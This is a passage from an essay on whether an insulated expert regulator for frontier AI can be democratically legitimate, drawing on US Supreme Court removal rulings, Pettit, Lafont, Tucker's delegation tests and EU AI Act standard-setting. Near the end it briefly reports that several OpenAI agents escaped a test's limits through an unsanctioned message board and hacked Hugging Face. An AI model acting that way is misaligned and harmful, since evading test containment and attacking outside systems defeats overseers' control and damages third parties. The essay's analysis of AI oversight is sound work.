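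A parliament can also strengthen elected leaders' control over the regulator without letting ministers fire people at will. It could dismiss the regulator's head by its own vote, or it could let a minister openly overrule a decision, as German law allowed the economics minister to do with the Federal Cartel Office. Repealing a law is also usually easier than in the United States, because a government with a parliamentary majority rarely faces a veto. This makes the regulator more accountable but its promises less credible.

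Roberts's worry about blame still applies. Suppose a regulator approves a model that later helps someone make a biological weapon. The minister says the regulator decided, and the regulator says it followed its mandate. Voters can tell who is right only if the mandate is clear enough.

The first premise of the objection is therefore too strong. Democratic control requires that elected representatives can correct an expert body within a reasonable time, and that voters can tell who is responsible for what. The power to dismiss any official at will is one way to achieve this. Democracy does not require that power, though the US Constitution may.

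### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the day of its FTC ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court exempted the central bank from it. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) arose from the president's attempt in August 2025 to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. He cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continues. They held that the president owed her notice and a chance to respond, and that "cause" for dismissal must be something substantial, not a pretext for finding a more agreeable governor. They did not decide whether the allegations were true.

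The government had not disputed that the Federal Reserve's protection was constitutional. The majority ruled on the question anyway because leaving it open would have cast doubt on one of the world's most important financial institutions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains.

Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, starts with the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. To restore trust, he says, Congress had to limit its own power and let somebody else create money. The directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered only to private stockholders. The president appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. In Roberts's view, the Federal Reserve continues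 this tradition under modern conditions.

Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, wanted directors able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". This is the commitment argument, made nearly two centuries before Kydland and Prescott. But Roberts relies on the fact that the founding generation insulated the Bank, and does not say that Congress may insulate any agency that faces such temptations. Expertise would not have been enough, since the Court had called the FTC a "body of experts" in 1935 and that did not protect its commissioners.

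The exception is also limited, because Congress may not give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy", as the Court is quoted in *SCOTUS*, a summary of the two rulings by the law firm Jones Day. Congress therefore cannot protect an AI regulator by placing it inside the central bank. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's present powers are close enough to monetary policy, and what happens to any that are not. Her question matters because the Federal Reserve also supervises banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

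### Whether the exception is principled

Justices who disagree about almost everything else here have trouble with the distinction between the Federal Reserve and other agencies. When the Court drew it in a 2025 order, Kagan, who would protect all the agencies, wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as theirs and called the majority's order a "puzzle", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas would have left the question alone or applied the FTC ruling to the Federal Reserve too. Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, the Congressional Research Service reports. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* sets Roberts's statement that an agency enforcing a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands,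 or quasis", beside his statement that he sees no reason why the central bank should be "trapped in amber".

The history is also disputable. In *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the legal scholar Jed Shugerman calls Roberts's claims about the two early banks inaccurate. Even on Roberts's account, the tradition was interrupted. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank in 1832, partly because he could not control it, and voters re-elected him. The country then had no central bank for about eighty years. Roberts blames the financial panics of that period largely on Jackson, which may be right, but that concerns results rather than consent. If long acceptance makes an institution legitimate, the independent commissions have at least as good a claim, since the first of them is 26 years older than the Federal Reserve.

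A better defence would be that money really is different, because politicians are always tempted to create surprise inflation and everyone loses when people come to expect it. The evidence on central bank independence gives this some support. This would be a principled distinction, but judges would have to decide whether each agency faced a commitment problem, and relying on tradition spares them that job. That is a respectable reason for a court to rely on tradition, but it doesn't help a legislature designing an AI regulator, because a red line on dangerous models could have exactly the problem that Hamilton described without having a precedent from 1791.

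### What remains for an American AI regulator

The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and thinks the Court might look for founding-era precedents before it allows others. Such a precedent for testing AI models is hard to imagine. If a federal agency writes binding rules for developers, grants licences or imposes fines, the president will almost certainly be able to dismiss its leaders at will.

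*Trump v. Slaughter* leaves more room for bodies that only inform. Roberts accepts that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work, and he distinguishes the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature". Congress could probably protect from removal the members of an expert board that tested frontier models and reported to legislators, who would write any red line themselves. That protection would be less secure if the board could force companies to hand over their models.

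In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, demand reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should also license models. He sees a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the authority to do this. He suggests that the president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, but concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

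The president could remove every member of this commission, so it fully meets the objection that experts must answer to elected leaders, but it loses most of the benefit of insulation. The promise would come from the person most likely to be tempted to break it. As in the earlier red-line example, it would hold only if breaking it hurt the president more than a waiver would help, and the next president would not have promised anything. Still, a public promise is better than none, because journalists and opponents could cite it against a president who breaks it.

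Another proposal would put much of the work outside government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It is funded by the industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but companies would later need to take part to release models in the United States.

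Voters would have only indirect control over this body. The president could dismiss the SEC's members, and the SEC would supervise the body's governors. The law or charter behind the body would determine whether the SEC could dismiss a governor over a bad decision. This matters little while participation is voluntary, since a company can leave. Once participation is compulsory, private delegation makes the objection stronger, because the governors hold public power and are further from voters than any FTC commissioner was.

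Supporters could point to the First Bank, whose private directors kept politicians away from the money supply. But the bank's stockholders had a stake in sound money, so their private interest supported the public purpose. AI developers make money by releasing models, and the expert body's purpose is to stop some releases. The body would be insulated from voters and exposed to the companies, but if companies are the main source of pressure for lax rules, it needs protection from them more than from voters.

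The Council on Foreign Relations shares some of these concerns. It compares the plan to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the firms whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest over time. The Council recommends that industry money should not fund decisions about what "safe" means, and that companies should pay only for shared testing tools. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but voters still could not remove the people who make those decisions.

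The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and some of the leading AI companies released in October 2026, goes further in the same direction. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation, and welcomes it in many ways but notes that questions remain. Because the commitment is voluntary, the final decision about a model presumably stays with the company's executives, whom the board can dismiss but voters cannot.

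The objection can apply to a private company, even though a company that releases a product is using its own freedom and not public power. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people who never bought it or agreed to the risk, and democracies normally decide by law how much danger of that kind to accept. Voters could punish a president for relying on a voluntary document, but by Roberts's reasoning they could not fairly blame the president for a release that the president had no power to stop.

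## The republican defence that citizens can contest what they do not elect

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks elections are only half of democratic control. The other half is contestation, the power of people affected by a decision to demand reasons for it, challenge it before an impartial forum and have it changed. If Pettit is right, citizens could control a regulator that no minister can dismiss, as long as they can challenge its decisions. The objection that experts must answer to elected leaders assumes that citizens can control officials only through elections.

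### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit takes his idea of freedom from the republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to James Madison and is unrelated to the American party. He holds that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with her at will, even if he never does, whereas many liberals consider her free as long as nobody interferes. In a passage that Axtmann (2019) quotes in *Freedom and Political Form*, Pettit writes that her choices then depend on "my will remaining a goodwill". He calls this condition domination.

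Suppose a landlord can evict a tenant whenever he likes but leaves her alone because he is fond of her. She will probably still think twice before complaining about the heating. Another landlord can evict his tenant only if he proves in court that she hasn't paid the rent. Neither landlord has interfered with anyone, but only the second tenant is free of domination.

Republicans object to a capable dictator who keeps inflation low because the dictator still dominates citizens, and a central bank that could do whatever it liked with the currency would dominate them in the same way.

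The state also interferes with people when it taxes them and enforces its laws. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that this is not domination if citizens share equally in controlling those in power. In the chapter *Democratic control*, he says that such control requires each individual to have an influence that makes a difference and does not depend on anyone's permission. That influence must also push the government in a direction that people accept.

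### Authors and editors

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, argues that this kind of control sometimes requires unelected bodies. With the idea of freedom added, the argument has five premises:

1. The state dominates its citizens unless they share equally in controlling it.
2. They need elections to put good policies on the agenda and contestation to get bad ones changed.
3. On some matters, elected politicians have interests that pull them away from the common good.
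4. A body at arm's length from politicians, bound by guidelines and open to challenge, will decide these matters less arbitrarily.
5. Democracy exists to make government follow reasons that the public accepts, not to carry out a collective will.

Pettit concludes that taking such decisions out of politicians' hands is compatible with democracy and sometimes necessary for it.

He explains the two kinds of control by comparing citizens to the authors and editors of a newspaper. Parties that compete for votes have a strong incentive to look for policies the public would support, so elections make citizens the indirect authors of the law. But elections are bad at stopping policies that serve only a majority or a few well-connected insiders, so citizens also need the powers of an editor, who can reject an article or demand changes. Writers who expect this take more care. The editor also shares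 responsibility for the articles she leaves unchanged, because she could have stopped them.

Politicians have the clearest stake in the outcome when they draw electoral boundaries, and nobody should be judge in their own cause. Pettit extends the argument to criminal sentencing. A crime committed by a prisoner on furlough badly hurt Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, in the 1988 presidential campaign, although his state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Pettit thinks politicians learned never to look soft on crime, whatever the evidence about prison. He proposes that arm's-length bodies handle policy on sentencing, prostitution and drugs, with parliament keeping ultimate control.

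Politicians could have similar motives over AI. A government might go easy on a developer that employs many people in a marginal constituency, or ban a useful model after one horrifying incident. But Pettit does not always prescribe experts. His sentencing commission would represent the people as a whole as well as the relevant experts. Where lobbies are the problem, he suggests polling about three hundred randomly chosen citizens after they have met to study and discuss the issue. If the main threat to AI rules is pressure from developers, his remedy is closer to a citizens' panel than to a board of engineers.

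The argument depends heavily on its premise about what democracy is for. Pettit concedes that anyone who thinks democracy means carrying out the people's collective will must regard his proposals as undemocratic. He gives only brief reasons for preferring his own view, including the difficulty of treating millions of people as a single agent with one will. *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit 2025) adds that the purely electoral sense of "democracy" dates only from the mid-nineteenth century, while the Greek word meant a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power. This history makes his use of the word reasonable, but it doesn't settle who should make the rules.

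### What contestation requires

Pettit wants contestation to be deliberative, inclusive and responsive, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 144*. For an expert body, this comes down to four requirements:

- **Published reasons.** People cannot argue against a decision if they do not know what it rests on.
- **Standing to object.** Those who bear the consequences must have a right to complain, and not only the companies that the body regulates.
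- **An impartial forum.** Pettit wants the courts, tribunals and ombudsmen who hear complaints about laws to be separate from the politicians who made them. By the same reasoning, an expert body should not be the final judge of complaints about itself.
- **Power to reverse.** The forum must be able to change the decision or send it back. Without this power, it offers a hearing and no control.

If citizens can contest decisions effectively, those who lose can blame what Pettit calls "tough luck" rather than somebody's ill will. Axtmann objects that losses often reflect differences in power and have little to do with luck. A fair complaints procedure does not remove those differences, and the people with the most to complain about may struggle to use it.

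### Whether contestation can do the work of votes

Urbinati (2010), in *Unpolitical Democracy*, criticises philosophers who support democracy but dislike its partisanship. She argues that they use deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures, hold a merely negative conception of democracy, and reduce political judgement to a kind of judgement suited to justice. The last charge is probably the most serious for Pettit. A judge applies an accepted standard and should not take sides, but citizens who argue about drug policy are also arguing about which standard to apply, and taking sides is a normal way of doing that.

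Pettit can reply that he would keep elections, that parliament would have final control over the arm's-length bodies, and that partisanship is plainly harmful when parties draw their own electoral boundaries. This is convincing for boundaries, because all parties can accept the guidelines before they know whom a given map will favour. It is less convincing for sentencing, where people disagree about what punishment is for. A capability red line for AI resembles sentencing in this respect. Fear can distort the debate, but people would still disagree if everyone were calm.

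Richard Bellamy accepts freedom as non-domination but rejects Pettit's way of securing it. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* contrasts Pettit's model with Bellamy's "political constitutionalism", which relies on ordinary democratic politics. Bellamy objects to the power to reverse majority decisions. If a court can strike them down, a few unelected people hold a power over everyone else that looks like domination. Equal votes give every citizen the same weight, and a government that ignores too many people's interests will lose to an opposition that doesn't. Those who lose a vote may think the policy wrong, but in Bellamy's words they do not dispute that it "was rightfully made".

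In *A militant defence of democracy*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) quotes this remark and replies that people who challenge a law in court because it violates their rights are disputing exactly that. She accepts that this cannot settle the matter, because Bellamy wants to change the practice. But she argues that legal challenges help minorities to whom an established majority might not otherwise listen, and a vote is weak protection for a group whose support no party needs to win. Hickey adds in *A rejoinder to Richard Bellamy* that, under his republican defence of judicial review, judges do not impose their own view of the best outcome. Bellamy's objection is also much weaker if parliament can overrule the forum by an ordinary vote, as it usually could with a tribunal that hears appeals against an AI regulator.

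Bellamy's emphasis on equality reveals a different weakness in contestation, which has no counterpart to "one person, one vote". Suppose a safety rule is worth €1 a year to each of 50 million people and costs each of five developers €4 million. The benefits total €50 million and the costs €20 million. Each developer would still pay lawyers a lot to fight the rule, while hardly any citizen would take an afternoon to defend it. Pettit takes this logic from the economist Mancur Olson and uses it against politics driven by lobbies, but it applies just as well to appeals. The best remedy is probably to give consumer groups, trade unions and similar organisations standing and money, so that somebody has a reason to object on the public's behalf.

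### Blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont criticises blind deference. In a reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she defines it as deferring to someone without any reason to expect that they will decide as you would if you had the relevant information. A citizen can therefore know nothing about monetary policy and still not defer blindly to the central bank, provided she has reason to think it pursues goals she shares. Obeying experts only because they are more likely to be correct is blind deference, since their correct answer may rest on values the citizen rejects.

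Lafont argues that parliament's power to abolish an expert body is not enough to make delegating to it democratic. Citizens who let a dictator decide everything would not live in a democracy, even if they could later change their minds. A right to complain is not enough either, because on its own it gives people no reason to expect decisions they could endorse.

Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that people can reasonably rely on others' judgement in many ways without doing so blindly. Lafont agrees and says she has no objection to delegation or indirect control. Pettit replies, in the passages Axtmann quotes, that unelected officials are "indicative" representatives, whom citizens can appoint under such tight constraints and precise briefs that their decisions indicate what the citizens would have decided. Axtmann suspects that such experts will decide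 in the people's stead, and concludes that Pettit has written the people out of democracy as a force for change.

Still, Pettit and Lafont reach similar positions on expert bodies. Lafont allows experts to set interest rates if citizens have first set the goals and priorities through an inclusive political process. A mandate to "keep AI safe" is too vague to be a commitment, and it would fail her test too, because citizens could not guess what the regulator would decide. Contestation can help, since a public record of reasons, complaints and reversals lets people see how a body tends to decide. Lafont considers effective rights of legal contestation necessary but not sufficient for self-government, and the vague mandate supports her view.

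### The AI Act's technical standards

The European Union relies on unelected experts to fill in parts of its AI Act. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and technical standards turn these into procedures that a company can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. A company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But if it follows a standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

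Experts can join JTC 21 by applying through their national standards body, and they see drafts as the work goes on. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, seventeen partner and liaison organisations can also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the network of equality bodies. Everyone else has to wait for the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) says that any stakeholder from a member country can then comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body. The enquiry on the quality management standard ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

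Many people are therefore entitled to object to a draft standard, at least on paper, but they must first know that it will affect them. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) describes a Dutch mother whom the tax authorities wrongly ordered to repay €30,000 in childcare benefits because of a faulty algorithm. Someone in her position is unlikely to have studied draft standards years earlier. The number of drafts is another obstacle. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 AI standards under development and 18 published ones.

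Objectors have much less power to get a draft changed. The national standards bodies vote on it, normally once at the enquiry and again on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry vote is positive and the second vote is skipped, CEN and CENELEC will deal with comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A trade union could therefore point out a serious gap during the enquiry and the standard could still be published with it, so the editorial power Pettit describes would affect only the next version.

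CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality-management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Risk management may be the more contentious subject, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to the national bodies for enquiry in May.

The forum is not impartial either, because the committee that drafts a standard also considers the comments on it. The main outside check comes from the European Commission, which reviews whether the substance of a finished standard is compatible with the Act before listing it. The Commission could therefore accept a choice that most of the public would reject, if the Act allows it. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object formally, and the Commission may then withdraw the listing. An individual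 has no such right and must persuade a member state or the Parliament to object.

Elected institutions can therefore reverse decisions, while individual citizens can do little more than comment. This arrangement suits those who want experts to answer to elected leaders better than it suits Pettit, who wants people to be "individually enabled to act as editors". CEN and CENELEC could come closer to his ideal by answering every substantial objection before publication and letting an independent panel send a draft back. These steps would cause delay, which the two bodies are trying to avoid because companies need the standards to apply the Act.

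### Secret evidence and irreversible harm

A decision is even harder to contest if the evidence is a confidential evaluation of a frontier model. Suppose a regulator approves a model because tests found that it gives amateurs little help in making a biological weapon. Publishing the questions and answers could help the amateurs, and developers could train later models on them, making the test unreliable. The regulator can therefore publish its rule and its conclusion, but not all the evidence behind the conclusion.

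Because of this secrecy, the people whom a wrongly approved model would endanger have almost nothing to base an appeal on. The developer knows its own model and will appeal if the regulator wrongly blocks it. Appeals will therefore correct overly strict decisions more often than overly lax ones. The regulator also cannot treat a lack of public protest as consent when the public lacks the information to judge its decisions.

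Special advocates could solve part of the problem. In some national security cases, British courts use these lawyers to examine the secret evidence and argue against the government. They generally cannot discuss the evidence with the person they represent, which is a major weakness. This would matter less for an AI evaluation, because an advocate for the public would need other experts more than instructions from a client. She could demand that a second team repeat the tests, and take the case to judges cleared to see the same evidence. Most citizens would still know nothing about the evidence, but their deference need not be blind in Lafont's sense if an organisation whose values they share had chosen the advocate.

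An appeal also takes time, and the effects of some decisions cannot be undone by the time it succeeds. If an expert body lets a developer publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them within hours. A court that overturned that decision six months later could not get the copies back. Pettit distinguishes consultation before a decision from appeal afterwards, and in this case only a challenge before release would do much good.

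The regulator could announce each approval a month before it takes effect and suspend it if someone raises a serious challenge. Suppose a month's delay loses society 2 units of benefit, one approval in fifty is wrong, and challengers would catch half of the errors. If a wrong approval does 500 units of harm, the waiting period prevents an expected harm of 500 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 5, which is more than the benefit lost. If the harm is only 100, it prevents 1, which is less. A waiting period therefore makes sense for the most dangerous models but not for every update to a chatbot. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients whom a model could have helped, so the regulator cannot assume that waiting is the safe choice.

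When a regulator urgently orders a developer to stop a release, it can act first and hear the appeal afterwards, because the developer can usually release the model later if it wins. Urgent approvals are harder. If a rival is about to release a similar model and ministers want an answer this week, outsiders will have no time to examine the evidence. Their only chance to contest the rule is beforehand, including what the test measures, how much help counts as too much and who sits on the body that decides.

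## Conditions for legitimate delegation, applied to frontier AI

A legislature that accepts delegation in principle still has to decide which powers over AI to delegate. The most detailed guidance is Paul Tucker's Principles for Delegation, in *Unelected Power*, which include tests for whether to delegate a task and rules for how to delegate it.

### Tucker's tests and rules

Tucker would insulate a body from both the government and the legislature only after wide public debate, and only if the task passes seven tests. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them in full. In short:

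1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. What society wants is fairly stable, and a major social cost is at stake.
3. The government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the policy instruments to work, and a community of relevant experts exists outside the body.
5. The body will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power.
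6. The legislature's committees can oversee how the body does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem to help bind them to the goal.

The commitment test gives the reason for insulation, but Tucker does not think it is enough to justify delegation. Commitment problems exist in every part of government, he writes in The Regulatory Review, so this test alone could justify delegating almost everything. Under the test on distribution and values, politicians keep control of tax and social security. The test on stable preferences also excludes a lot. Financial stability passes because nobody seriously calls for more financial crises, but Tucker thinks the public is too divided over environmental policy for it to pass.

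He sets further rules for tasks that pass. The legislature must set an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can broadly understand. If there are several objectives, it must rank them strictly, so that the body pursues a lower one only as far as the higher one allows. A committee of equal members must decide by vote. Its members must serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The body must publish the principles by which it will use its discretion, and enough data for others to check its forecasts. It may not create crimes, impose ruinous fines or restrict people's freedom more than its purpose requires. The law must also settle in advance what happens when an emergency pushes the body to the limits of its powers.

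The rule against ruinous fines fits AI poorly, because a regulator that forbids the release of a company's main product could ruin the company without fining it. The legislature itself would at least have to write down the grounds for such an order.

### Whether experts may make value choices

Tucker's test on distribution resembles Majone's distinction between policies that can benefit everyone and policies that take from some people to give to others. Majone would leave only the first kind to independent regulators. Applied literally, his distinction would rule out delegating nearly all safety regulation. For example, a safety rule that costs a developer €20 million and spares other people €100 million of expected harm would fail because the developer is worse off, even though society gains €80 million.

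Andreas Føllesdal and Simon Hix, two critics of Majone, instead propose a scale from pure redistribution to pure efficiency, and put product standards and safety protection at the efficiency end. They think such decisions may be best kept away from politics once the laws are in place. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Borders of Technocracy*, doubts even this. Regulators have reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate. When the evidence is that uncertain, an official who approves a product risks one kind of error to avoid another, which is a value choice even if nobody intends to redistribute anything.

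Fjørtoft therefore wants the demands on an expert body to rise with the chance that it is wrong and the harm its errors would do. Transparency may be enough when both are low, but when they are high, the body needs a robust way to bring the public's values into its analysis as well as its final decisions. Mistaken advice usually does less harm than a mistaken binding order, so the same experts could face lighter demands as advisers than as regulators.

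The political theorist Jens van ’t Klooster argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020) that unelected officials may sometimes make political choices. There are too few elected officials to make them all, and a ban would stop voters' representatives from delegating even when they thought it best. He asks whether the government can justify the delegation with plausible facts and reasonable moral beliefs. It has to show that better policy makes up for the control it loses.

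In a review of Tucker's book, van ’t Klooster doubts that any central bank can pass the test on distribution. After the financial crisis, the Bank of England bought large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. By its own estimate, this made the poorest tenth of households about £3,000 richer and the wealthiest households about £350,000 richer on average. As van ’t Klooster reads it, the test allows such effects if the mandate tells officials how to handle the choices involved. But he thinks a mandate that precise would need frequent updates, which would undermine independence. This problem would be worse for an AI mandate, because the technology changes faster than banking does.

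Van ’t Klooster favors limits on experts' discretion. He concludes that central banks need democratic reform because their tools and goals have expanded beyond what the original arguments for their independence justified.

### Whether good reasons are enough

Several scholars in Oslo tie legitimacy to how experts justify their decisions. In his edited volume *The Accountability of Expertise*, Eriksen (2021) develops a "public reason model" of legitimacy. In earlier work he called an institution legitimate if its decisions could be expected to gain acceptance in a reasoned public discussion. According to Fjørtoft, Andreas Eriksen, another contributor to the volume, would have agencies base their value judgements on a framework that the public can consult, such as their mandate. Holst and Molander outline mechanisms for holding experts accountable, and say that a democracy must also meet requirements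 of respect and inclusion.

The political theorist Leah Downey replies in *Democratic Central Banking* (2022) that officials could hold a well-informed, high-quality discussion and still decide arbitrarily. She argues that democracy requires the people and their representatives to have the power to steer policy. She criticises what she calls "guardrails and compliance", in which a legislature sets limits in advance and then only checks that the experts stay within them. Her dissertation, *Democratizing Money* (2021), proposes that Congress regularly renew the Federal Reserve's charter and give the Fed annual guidance on the creation and allocation of credit.

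This contradicts Tucker, who regards even frequent budget approvals as a threat to independence. Annual policy instructions would give legislators much more control. Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, a review of Downey's *Our Money*, objects that legislators have many other problems to handle. He points out that Congress has changed the Federal Reserve's powers many times since 1980 without running the Fed, and wonders whether Congress would also have to choose which antitrust cases to bring. His objection is convincing against yearly guidance, but renewing a charter every few years would take much less of a legislature's time.

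The conflict between Tucker and Downey is easier to settle for AI than for money, because the promise does not have to last as long. Someone who lends money for thirty years cares about inflation thirty years from now, while a developer mainly needs to know which rules will apply when its next model is finished. Suppose a model takes a year from the start of training to release, and developers start new ones at a steady rate. If the legislature changes the rules every year, they will change during every model's development. If it renews the charter every five years, four models in five will be released under the charter that applied when their training began. The legislature could give the developers of the remaining fifth the same certainty by applying any change, stricter or looser, only to models whose training begins afterwards.

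### Two AI tasks, test by test

Tucker's tests apply to particular tasks, so a single verdict on "AI regulation" as a whole means little. Tasks range from narrow ones, such as checking whether a developer's security could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, to broad ones, such as deciding whether a developer may build a certain model at all. The verdicts below are judgements about present conditions, and several are open to dispute.

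| Tucker's test | Checking a developer's security | Deciding whether a model may be built | Would better measurement change the verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | Passes. The law can name the attackers to keep out, and inspectors can stage break-ins. | Fails. "Safe enough to build" has no agreed meaning. | Partly. It would help to monitor a goal, but not to choose one. |
| Stable preferences about a major cost | Passes. Hardly anyone wants thieves to have dangerous models. | Fails. The stakes are high, but people disagree about how much danger the benefits are worth. | Perhaps. People might agree more about the danger, but not about how much to accept. |
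| Commitment problem | Mostly fails. Developers can usually add protection later, so the government can insist on it at any time. | Passes in part. Giving way becomes more tempting once developers have spent billions on data centres. | No. The problem lies in politicians' incentives. |
| Reliable instruments and outside experts | Passes. Computer security is an established profession. | Fails. Officials would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. | Yes, if it made those predictions reliable. |
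| No big choices about distribution, values or power | Mostly passes. Developers pay for the protection but also benefit from it. | Fails. The decision affects who benefits, who bears the danger and which companies lead. | No. It could show who gains and who loses, but not who should. |
| Legislative oversight | Passes if a committee can read confidential reports. | Doubtful. Legislators would have to judge a forecast. | Yes, if the committee could see the results. |
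| Esteem for doing the job | Doubtful. Success is invisible to the public, though other security experts may notice good work. | Doubtful. Nobody can tell whether a refusal prevented a disaster. | Partly. A visible record would help, but companies could still offer more money. |

The security check does well on most of Tucker's tests but poses little commitment problem, so by those tests an ordinary agency under a minister could do it. Money and Banking makes a similar point about the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose traditional work of enforcing disclosure rules posed no serious commitment problem. An ordinary agency would no longer be suitable for the security check if developers could persuade ministers to relax inspections, because Tucker also counts pressure from special interests as a commitment problem.

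Fairness might be another reason to insulate security inspectors from politicians. Tucker accepts it as a ground for insulating officials who judge individual cases, but not for giving them the power to issue rules. An inspector who reports to a minister may be lenient with the minister's allies, as Justice Sotomayor feared would happen at the Federal Trade Commission. The inspectors could therefore have protected jobs if elected politicians approved the security standard.

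Letting experts insulated from politics decide whether a model may be built might help the government keep its word, but they would also have to decide how much danger the public should accept, and for whose benefit. Tucker considers it "sensible" to keep a task under political control if it cannot satisfy his principles, and thinks that redesigning the agency cannot fix the legitimacy problem created by delegating such a task. Elected representatives should decide whether a model may be built, with experts advising them.

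A third task is to judge a finished model against a red line written by the legislature. The temptation to grant a waiver is strongest here, and a precise mandate can settle at least some of the value choices in advance. This task provides most of the case for an insulated AI regulator. Tucker's rule on multiple missions would also stop a legislature from adding the other two tasks for convenience. The rule requires that each mission involve its own commitment problem and pass the other tests, and that combining them bring materially better results.

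### What better measurement could not fix

If legislators judge an AI regulator by its results, a decade without a disaster is only weak evidence that it is doing its job. Suppose the law requires the regulator to keep the risk of an AI disaster to 1 per cent a year. A regulator that meets this target has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). One that lets the risk grow to five times the target still has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60).

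Legislators would have to rely on earlier signs, such as test results. These signs could improve a great deal, but a regulator can hardly rely on a test that the model can break out of. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the first subject of *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British government from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

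Even a reliable test does not help a legislature that cannot see the results. Bank supervisors insist that they cannot publish a bank's condition, so legislators cannot hold them to account until the bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it conflicts with democratic values. Secrecy about AI tests creates the same problem, so a committee with access to confidential results would be part of any solution.

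No measurement would settle the choices about values. Suppose we knew for certain that a new model would save 10,000 lives through better medicines and that 1,000 people would die through its misuse. Some people would build it because it saves 9,000 lives overall, while others would object that the people who die never agreed to the risk.

### Independence from the companies

Neither Tucker's seven tests for delegating to a body nor his rules for designing it mention the companies it regulates. The closest is the test on esteem, which could give an official a reason to resist a job offer from one of them. This is a serious gap for AI, because many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have helped to build one. Such experts may favour the industry without being corrupt, simply because working there taught them which risks to take seriously.

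A recent British case shows how hard such conflicts are to manage. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) does not regulate AI, but it spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to take a job at Anthropic. They agreed in August that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage, according to a letter by the science minister, McDonald (2026).

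The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. She described Clifford's new post as a global lobbying role and his plan to remain chair as "a clear conflict of interest". She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal, where an official steps aside from particular decisions.

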